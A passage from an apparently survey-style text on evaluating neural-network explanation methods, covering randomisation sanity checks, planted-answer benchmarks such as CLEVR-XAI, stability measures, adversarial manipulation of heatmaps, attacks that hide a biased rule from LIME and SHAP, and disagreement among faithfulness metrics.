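Here $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the one after randomisation, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose score falls in the $i$-th bin. The entropy $\xi$ is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. A random network's outputs carry little information, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful heatmap to have higher entropy after randomisation. An attribution made of random numbers has about the same entropy before and after, so it should score about zero, whereas it would do well on the original check.

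The formula counts the scores in each bin but ignores which pixels have them, so it can miss a complete change of explanation. If randomisation turns the attribution $(3,1,1)$ into $(1,3,1)$, a different pixel ranks first, but the bin counts stay the same and the result is zero. If it turns $(3,1,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$, the same pixel ranks first and the result is 0.73. A good result shows that randomisation spread the scores more evenly, which is only loosely related to whether they depend on the model in the right way.

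Rankings changed a lot under the new check. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, ranked above the gradient methods. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original check, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than they did. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was random, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no version of the check.

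The original check and the two revised ones were scored for reliability, based on whether they gave steady results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. Scores ran from about 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, one of the two revised checks scored highest, but neither beat the original every time, and some margins were tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650. A reliable check also isn't necessarily valid, since it can give steady results about the wrong thing.

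### The task can hide the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a different problem. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, just as a trained network should. The heatmaps for the two networks can then be alike even if the explanation method is perfectly sensitive to the model. ImageNet photographs, which often have one large object in the centre, may have the same problem.

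In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over several tasks. If $S(x; M)$ is the heatmap of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

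where the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. The original check uses a single natural task.

They then designed tasks on which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one wouldn't. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. The guided backpropagation map for this network clearly differed from the map for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. On the same picture, the first network's map highlighted the shape and the second's highlighted the digit.

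This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. It doesn't show that the method is as good as the plain gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld present example heatmaps but no similarity scores. They also worry that a check both methods pass is too weak to help anyone choose between them. Still, their comparison of two trained networks on one image has an advantage over scrambling, because both networks are competent at different tasks, while a scrambled network is unlike anything a person would want explained.

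### Building the answer in

Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks, so they also knew which object a correct heatmap should highlight. In their hardest task, they joined two small photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a second group that included baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. Heatmaps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted that photograph, while those for networks not trained on this task covered both.

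The simplest test of this kind uses a model whose formula people can read. A researcher explains the model's predictions as if it were a black box, then compares the explanations with the formula. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any prediction. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words.

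A test based on a known formula has a clear answer when the formula is a weighted sum. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all agree. For $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with every input equal to 1, both $(3,2,2)$ and $(3,1,1)$ are defensible, even though the formula is known. The test can still include a feature $x_4$ that does not appear in the formula, and any method that gives it credit is wrong. But a method that can recover ten words from a short formula might fail on a network with a hundred layers.

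To test explanations of deep networks, researchers plant the answer in the training data. They might label images at random as one of two classes, then add a watermark to every image in one class and to none in the other. Because the labels are random, the original content is useless for classifying new images, and a network that does well on them must be using the watermark. Without random labels, the network could still recognise the classes from the original content. Zhou and colleagues built a test on this principle in 2022.

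The argument still works when the content is partly informative. Suppose that no network can exceed 70% accuracy from the content alone, half the images have a watermark, and the trained network reaches 95%. If the researcher erases the watermarks, the network's accuracy can't exceed 70%, so its answer must change on at least 25% of all images. Only watermarked images can change, so the watermark decides the answer on at least half of them. A method that highlights the watermark on fewer than half of them must therefore miss it on some images where it decides the answer. The researcher can't identify these images from the accuracy figures, but can find them by erasing the watermark from each image and checking whether the answer changes.

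Another difficulty with planted shortcuts is that the evidence for the class without watermarks is the watermark's absence, which a heatmap has no obvious place to show.

### Questions about coloured blocks

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows between 3 and 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, drawn from eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 possible answers. Different questions about the same image concern different objects, so an explanation method can't do well by always highlighting whatever stands out. The plain surface gives the network no background scenery to use as a clue.

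The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to each object, so the benchmark has an exact mask for each of 39,761 simple questions. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or locating several objects, and for these the correct mask is less definite. One example refers to objects the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds three other small objects, and the widest also includes a large shiny cylinder that one step of the question selects. Arras and colleagues provide all three because there is no single way to define which objects are relevant.

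They score a heatmap in two ways. If $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $G$ is the set of pixels in the mask, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top}_{|G|} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose an image has six pixels with scores 5, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the mask covers the first two. The mass accuracy is $6/10 = 0.6$. The two highest scores are 5 and 2, and only the first is in the mask, so the rank accuracy is $1/2 = 0.5$.

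Both measures depend on the size of the mask. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score has a mass accuracy of 0.05 when the mask covers 5% of the image and 0.30 when it covers 30%. A study should therefore report the uniform heatmap's score beside its own result.

Arras and colleagues used this benchmark to compare ten explanation methods on one type of network, and reported that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons. They tried several versions of each method. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so each method gives a pixel three scores, and they also tried ten ways of combining these into one. They reported the best result for each method and measure, without using separate data to choose it. Methods with more settings therefore had more chances to do well, and a user with an unfamiliar network and no masks couldn't tune a method this way.

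### Checking that the model learned the rule

Every test with a planted answer assumes that the network uses the feature the test's designer had in mind. If the network reaches the right answer using something else, a faithful heatmap gets a poor score. In CLEVR-XAI, for example, objects cast shadows that lie outside their masks, and a network could use a shadow to recognise a shape. It might also compare a sphere with its neighbours to judge whether the sphere is tiny.

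High accuracy on new data is the first thing to check. A single correct answer is weak evidence, because a guess between two materials is right half the time. On Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, the network was only about 77% accurate, so it may not have followed the rule on nearly a quarter of the images.

A stronger check changes one thing at a time. The researcher can redraw a scene with the sphere in a different material and confirm that the answer changes, then recolour a neighbour and confirm that it doesn't. The altered scenes look like the others in the collection, so this avoids the problem with grey squares. The check also shows which objects the network uses on that image, so the researcher can discard cases where the network broke the rule.

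Even a network that follows the rule may use only part of the planted feature. If one corner of a watermark is enough to identify it, a faithful heatmap may highlight only that corner. Mass accuracy can still be perfect, but rank accuracy drops if the remaining top-ranked pixels are outside the watermark. For this reason, Arras and colleagues avoid measures that require the heatmap to cover the whole object.

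Success on planted features may not carry over to natural data. A planted watermark is small, sharp and often the only useful clue, whereas in an ordinary photograph a network may combine fur, ears, grass and lighting, many of which are redundant or matter only together. Finding a planted feature shows that a method works for clues of that kind, and a method that misses an obvious one is unlikely to be reliable on subtler ones. People who search for a shortcut without knowing what it looks like also face a harder task than a program that already has a mask marking its location.

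### Overlap with a region that a person drew

Dembinsky and colleagues put artificial data and human annotations in the same group of metrics, and researchers often score both with the same formula, but what the score measures depends on where the target region came from. In CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy estimates faithfulness if the network learned the rule. When a person has outlined an object in a natural photograph, the same calculation measures localisation, which is how well the heatmap agrees with the outline.

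The two can differ when a network uses the surroundings, such as the leaf in the butterfly photograph. In an extreme case that Arras and colleagues cite, classifiers detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape, so a faithful heatmap would have to highlight the hills. A method can also score well on localisation without explaining anything. In the pointing game, a heatmap succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and always choosing the centre of the photograph works well.

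Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined the difference on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Each patient had one of three types of tumour, and radiologists had outlined every tumour. They trained one network normally and another with CGC, a method that encourages the Grad-CAM map to move with the image, so flipping a scan should flip its heatmap. CGC doesn't use the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

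| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pixel is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localisation scores rose, while the three removal tests gave one improvement, one decline and one tie. The removal results don't support the conclusion that the explanations had become more faithful, which a reader might draw from the localisation scores alone.

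The insertion and deletion scores don't show that faithfulness stayed the same either. The differences in area are no larger than the variation between splits, and Akter and colleagues trained with a single random seed. The two columns also come from different networks, and Samek and colleagues found that removal scores can change with the network even when the explanation method stays the same. The second network may rely more on the tumour than the first, in which case its heatmaps should have moved towards the tumour.

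Both networks identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours, yet less than 6% of the heatmap's total score fell on the tumour. Either Grad-CAM missed the evidence the networks were using, or the networks were using something other than the tumour. Earlier research on this dataset found that other parts of the scan can reveal the type of tumour, partly because the type affects which slice of the brain the dataset includes. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the tumour could therefore accurately show that a network relies on the wrong evidence, and training the heatmap to overlap the tumour could hide this fault.

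## Does the explanation hold still when the input barely changes

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the model's output hardly changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical reason to care about it. A doctor might use the heatmap of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a nearly identical image gets the same diagnosis but its heatmap highlights a different area, the doctor has no good reason to choose either area.

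*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) adds that people often use an explanation to predict how the model will treat similar cases. That only works if the explanation still holds for those cases.

### Measuring how far the scores move

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with a local Lipschitz estimate. It compares how far the scores move with how far the input moved, and takes the worst case nearby:

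$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the double bars give the length of a vector, and $\epsilon$ sets how near the other inputs must be to $x$. Lower values of the measure mean more stability.

For the model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values at any input are $(3x_1,\ x_2x_3,\ x_2x_3)$. Starting from the input $(1,1,1)$, raising $x_2$ to 1.1 changes them from $(3,1,1)$ to $(3,1.1,1.1)$. The scores change by $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.141$ and the input by 0.1, so the ratio is 1.41. Gradient times input changes from $(3,2,2)$ to $(3,2.2,2.2)$, a ratio of 2.83.

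These ratios are only lower bounds on the estimate, because other changes may be worse. For Shapley values, the worst case within a distance of 0.1 is a change in $x_1$ alone, with a ratio of 3. For gradient times input, the worst case is raising $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, with a ratio of about 4.1. The score for $x_1$ rises in proportion to $x_1$. Most people wouldn't call that unstable, but the formula counts it as instability.

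Software can't check every nearby input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide where to look next. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search usually finds a smaller maximum, so this favoured LIME and SHAP. Even so, they concluded that methods that perturb the input, such as these two, are less stable than gradient-based methods. For records made up of categories, where a change of 0.1 means little, they compared only real records that lie close together. They set no threshold for a good value, because what is reasonable depends on the application.

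Yeh and colleagues use a simpler measure, max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps. Two inputs on opposite sides of a kink can be arbitrarily close, so the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit there. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are finite. Average sensitivity uses the mean change over the sampled inputs instead of the maximum.

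Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random inputs near the original, after rescaling each explanation to a length of 1. In the small model, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the raw scores by 0.14 for Shapley values and 0.28 for gradient times input, but after rescaling the changes are only 0.038 and 0.048. For an image with thousands of pixels, 50 random inputs can easily miss the worst case, so the estimate probably understates how much a deliberate attack could change the explanation.

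### Percentage changes

Gradient times input looked twice as unstable as Shapley values in the raw numbers, although the scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ rose by 10% under both methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore compare percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

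where the inner divisions are feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means instability. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 now gives 1.41 for both methods.

A feature that hardly matters can dominate the formula's result, because a rise in its score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a doubling. The numerator is also undefined when a score is exactly zero.

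Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the size of the input change is the wrong comparison if the model behaves differently on the two inputs. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found nearby points that it put in the same class but represented internally much more like the other class. The explanation should change between such points. They propose two more measures, which divide by the percentage change in the network's internal representation or by the change in its output. In the small model, the output rises by 0.2, so relative output stability for this change is $0.141/0.2 = 0.71$ under both methods.

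They estimated all three measures on 100 test records from each of three datasets, on credit, bail and income, with 50 altered copies of each record. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures that take the model's behaviour into account, by 12.7% on average.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on all of these measures, even if it contains no information. An attribution of $(1,1,1)$ for all inputs and all models is one example. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about max-sensitivity, so they report infidelity alongside it.

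*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It calls a set of highlighted features stable if the model's prediction rarely changes when a few more features are added. In one of its examples, LIME and SHAP highlight mostly the same parts of an image but have very different stability rates. These rates describe the prediction rather than the explanation, so they can't be compared with Lipschitz estimates.

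### Changes that don't come from the input

An explanation can change even when the input stays the same. LIME fits its formula to randomly altered copies of the input, and most versions of SHAP sample subsets of features, so running either one twice can give different explanations. Only two of the 41 groups of metrics in the catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues address consistency between runs, while six address stability.

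Suppose software estimates the Shapley values of the small model by drawing random orders of the features. In each order, $x_2$ adds either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The average over $m$ orders has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.1 for 100 orders. The score for $x_2$ will typically differ by about 0.14 between two runs on the same input, which is more than the 0.1 change that came from raising $x_2$.

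This noise can greatly inflate a Lipschitz estimate. The typical distance between the two sets of scores is 0.2 however close the inputs are, so if the inputs are 0.001 apart, noise alone gives a ratio of about 200. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't separate sampling noise from the effect of the input, so some of the instability they found in LIME may be noise. A researcher can measure the noise by explaining the same input several times, or remove it from the comparison by using the same random draws for both inputs. A user who runs the software once still gets the noise, so a study should report it too.

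Retraining a network can also change its explanations, because training starts from random numbers and the same data and code can produce different networks. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal throughout the training data, one run might learn $3x_1 + 2x_2^2$ and another $3x_1 + 2x_3^2$. The two networks agree whenever $x_2 = x_3$, but their Shapley values at $(1,1,1)$ are $(3,2,0)$ and $(3,0,2)$, and each attribution is faithful to its own network.

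Whether this matters depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the network that made the decision, so it doesn't matter what another network would have used. A scientist who wants to know whether $x_2$ affects the outcome in the world should look for scores that stay similar after retraining, rather than rely on either network alone.

Choices made before training can have a similar effect. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compared classifiers built on different measures of the distance between cases. It concludes that explanations based on different measures may not be interchangeable, even when the classifiers perform similarly, and recommends reporting the choice of measure as part of the model.

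### Same prediction, different heatmap

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter the heatmap as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. The heatmaps from all three methods changed dramatically, while the network's confidence barely changed. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the focus of the heatmap to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

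Randomly raising or lowering each pixel's value by the same small amount also changed which pixels scored highest. The top 1,000 pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. But the overall shape of the heatmap stayed much the same, so a study that reports only the overlap of top pixels can exaggerate the change a viewer would notice.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new heatmap in advance. If $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ the target and $g$ the network's list of class probabilities, they adjusted the picture $x'$ to minimise

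$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The manipulation gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another heatmap spell out "this explanation was manipulated". It worked on six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, and on four networks. In the main experiment, with 100 pictures per explanation method, every picture kept its predicted class and the typical change in the output was around 0.001.

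This is possible because a function's slope can change sharply while its value barely changes. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x_1)$ to the small model changes the output by at most 0.001, but makes the slope for $x_1$ swing between 2 and 4. Moving $x_1$ by about 0.003 can then halve its gradient, while the output changes by only about 0.01. Integrated gradients would barely change, because it averages the slope over the whole path and the swings cancel out. But completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so in a network with many interacting pixels an attacker can still shift credit from one pixel to another.

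Dombrowski and colleagues prove a version of this for the gradient. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the direction of the gradient can change by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. The bound therefore allows large changes in the heatmap when a network's surfaces are sharply curved.

### A model that hides its rule

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) manipulated explanations by altering the model rather than the input. They built classifiers that decided real cases by a single sensitive feature, such as race or gender, but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial copies of each input that LIME and SHAP create. LIME and SHAP base their explanations on the model's outputs for those copies, so the explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule.

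They tested this on records of criminal defendants, data on crime in US communities, and German credit records. When the harmless rule used one feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant and community record in the test sets and for 91% of the credit records. The trick worked less reliably on SHAP, moving the top rank away from the sensitive feature in 84% of the defendants' records, 100% of the community records and 85% of the credit records. When the harmless rule used two features, SHAP's figures fell to 67% for the defendants' records and 71% for the community records.

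On real records, the classifiers built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule for 91% of the defendants, 80% of the credit records and 75% of the communities, while those built to fool LIME agreed with it on every record.

These experiments show that auditors can't rely on a LIME or SHAP explanation to rule out bias when a model's developer has a motive to deceive. An auditor could still find the bias in the rule for defendants simply by counting the decisions for each group, because the rule predicted reoffending for every African American and for nobody else. A subtler rule would be harder to catch this way.

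The disguise fails if the model can't tell the artificial copies from real records, so one defence is to make the copies more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to protect LIME and SHAP from this attack.

Gradient methods have a related weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's slopes can be chosen freely in directions where the data never vary. In the data where $x_2$ always equals $x_3$, adding $c(x_2 - x_3)$ to the small model changes no prediction, but turns the gradient at $(1,1,1)$ into $(3,\ 2+c,\ 2-c)$. A developer could make $x_2$ appear irrelevant by setting $c = -2$, but could not change the slope for $x_1$ this way if $x_1$ varies independently of the other features. Photographs leave much more room for such changes, because neighbouring pixels are so closely related that real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space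 of possible pixel values.

### When a faithful explanation should change

The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. The two heatmaps differ because the network is fragile, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the explanation methods are broken.

An accurate explanation can be unstable. Suppose a lender scores a couple by the larger of their two incomes, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The gradient is $(1,0)$ at $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(0.99, 1)$. The output is 1 both times and the inputs are almost the same, yet the Lipschitz ratio is 100. The gradient changes this much because the model switches from one income to the other. A method that gave the same explanation for both couples would do better on every stability measure but would hide the switch.

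Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging the model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that matters for one picture but not the next. Someone who wants to understand what the model has learned about the world needs the features it uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

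### What smoothing gives up

Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input makes it more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, and of a variant of LIME, can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. The proof covers the exact average, but software averages a limited number of copies, which adds some sampling noise.

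In the example of the two incomes, smoothing with enough noise gives scores close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both couples. Whether these are better than the plain gradient's $(1,0)$ depends on how much the incomes change. If one income at a time rises or falls by 0.005, starting from $(1, 0.99)$, the plain gradient predicts the change in the output exactly, while the smoothed scores are always off by half the change in income. If the rise or fall is 0.5 instead, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.12 and the smoothed scores have 0.06, because the second income can now become the larger one.

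Sarpong and Commey argue that stability and faithfulness aren't strictly opposed, and that the choice is between an explanation that is faithful at one input and one that is faithful on average over that input's neighbourhood.

This helps explain what Yeh and colleagues found when they applied SmoothGrad to several methods. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 50 images. Lower is better in every column.

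| Images and method | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Smoothing improved stability without reducing fidelity, though on ImageNet the gain in fidelity was tiny or absent. But these infidelity scores used large changes, such as removing whole squares of the image, where smoothing should help. They don't show that a smoothed explanation is as accurate about small changes. Square, which Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity, had the best infidelity on ImageNet (0.04) but the worst max-sensitivity (1.33), so anyone choosing by stability would have rejected it.

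Dombrowski and colleagues defend against manipulated pictures by replacing the kinks in the network with smooth curves. They compute the heatmap on this smoothed network and keep the original for predictions. This largely restored the original heatmaps of these pictures, and made new attacks harder even when the attacker targeted the smoothed network. The method takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. But the heatmap now describes a different network from the one that made the prediction, so a researcher should check how closely the two networks agree.

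A developer who controls training can make the model itself smoother. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes chosen to fool it, lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of its gradient explanations. Because the model itself is then stable, its explanations are stable without any need to average out its behaviour.

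## Why faithfulness scores disagree, and what has been proved

Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient on the removal test that Binder and colleagues ran, but did badly on the randomisation check. Here the metrics disagree, because they rank the same explanations differently. Explanation methods can also disagree with each other about the same prediction. The two problems need separate treatment, because a better metric wouldn't make LIME and integrated gradients return the same attribution scores, and methods that agree can all be wrong.

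### Different explanations of one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. One described a loan denial for which one explanation listed a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another listed it as a reason against.

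All but one of the 25 thought that scores from different methods can't be compared directly, so they didn't count different numbers as a disagreement. Most cared about whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features, it is

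$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method's top three features are income, debt and age, and another's are debt, income and age, the feature agreement is 1 and the rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement and signed rank agreement also consider whether the scores are positive or negative. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how the two methods order a set of features chosen by the user, such as salary and credit score.

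Feature agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many features there are. With seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists score 0.71 on average. High agreement can also hide a real difference. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the attributions $(3,2,2)$ and $(3,1,1)$ match in order and sign but imply different effects for removing $x_2$.

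Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed with each other across different types of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientist either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

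One response is to train models whose explanations conflict less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. The resulting model could be easier to explain, since several explanation methods give the same answer when a model is a plain weighted sum. But agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because methods based on the same assumption can be wrong in the same way.

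### Different verdicts on one explanation

Psychologists judge an anxiety questionnaire by whether it gives consistent results and agrees with other questionnaires on the same subject, because they can't check the answers against anxiety itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests of this kind to metrics for heatmaps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests showed that the metrics do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable, and advise against using faithfulness as the only criterion.

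Schiller and colleagues also checked eight of their own metrics on wine data and handwritten digits. These metrics score uncertainty attributions, which show how much each feature contributes to the model's uncertainty rather than to its output. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, but agreement between methods was low. The researchers conclude that no single metric is enough.

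*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, tested 13 explanation methods on four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. It ranked the methods by each metric on eight datasets, then calculated the rank correlation between metrics. A correlation of 1 means two metrics rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

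Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated with those five at around 0.5 to 0.65. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two metrics with a correlation in that range rank about three in ten pairs of methods in opposite orders. Two more metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest.

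Saifullah and colleagues judged monotonicity and infidelity unsuitable for the models they tested. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was almost always 0 because slight noise in the removal curve is enough to fail the test. Infidelity scores were nearly identical for all methods except the two based on attention weights. The study used a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input, so its conclusion about infidelity may not hold for versions that remove whole patches.

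They also suggest that agreement between the other metrics should increase confidence in the results. It should to some extent, but all of those metrics replaced the same groups of features with the same baseline values, so a bad baseline would affect them all. Occlusion, which they consider the most faithful method overall, also computes its scores using those baseline values.

Occlusion, raw attention weights and integrated gradients scored best across all the criteria, but even these methods produced conflicting explanations of the same model. On one collection of scanned documents, raw attention suggested that a model relied mainly on the page image, which supplied up to 80% of the top features, while integrated gradients suggested that it relied mainly on the text.

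Tomsett and colleagues found that metrics disagree before Saifullah and colleagues did, and so did Klein and colleagues in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a comparison of methods and metrics known as LATEC. Saifullah and colleagues cite both.

### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric can fail by giving a different score when the explanation has hardly changed, or the same score when the explanation has become useless. The reliability scores for the randomisation checks, described earlier, test for both failures with small and large disturbances. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics.

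The Monotonicity metric shows why a test needs both small and large disturbances. It returns 0 for almost every explanation, so it looks perfectly stable under small disturbances. We can tell that it measures nothing only because large disturbances, which should change its score, don't.

Another approach, which Shanklin and colleagues attribute to Chan and colleagues (2022), is to count how often a metric scores faithful explanations above random ones. This is a useful minimum requirement, but a metric could meet it easily and still fail to distinguish between two good methods.

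As Shanklin and colleagues point out, neither approach shows that the quantity a metric measures deserves to be called faithfulness.

### What toolkits standardise

Software toolkits make it easier to compute the same metric in the same way. The Quantus toolkit accepts explanations from any method that gives one importance score per feature. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) count nine Quantus metrics for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness and eight of other kinds. Schiller and colleagues put the total at over 30. They also cite a survey in which Quantus covered six of the twelve Co-12 properties, more than any other toolkit surveyed.

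Two teams can both report scores from Quantus and have tested different things, because users still have to choose the metrics and their settings. Pereira and colleagues used Quantus to test LIME, feature ablation and a version of SHAP on tables of data. One of the five metrics they picked, selectivity, was available only for images, so they reshaped each record to make the software treat every feature as a pixel. For the two sensitivity metrics, they chose to make 20 altered copies of each record and had to decide how far to alter them.

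OpenXAI (Agarwal et al., 2022) includes two faithfulness metrics. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and averages the size of the change in the output, so a higher value is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same to the remaining features, so a lower value is better. Both take the area under the curve as the number of top features varies, which avoids choosing a single cut-off, but the results still depend on the kind of noise.

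PGI measures how much the output changes, in either direction, when noise is added to the features an explanation selects. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those features are removed. For the model $3x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(1,1)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 4. Comprehensiveness is therefore higher for an explanation that selects $x_1$. PGI is higher for one that selects $x_2$, because the same amount of noise changes the output more when added to $x_2$. Both scores are correct by their own definitions, so the user has to decide whether evidence against the prediction should count.

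### Three choices in a faithfulness score

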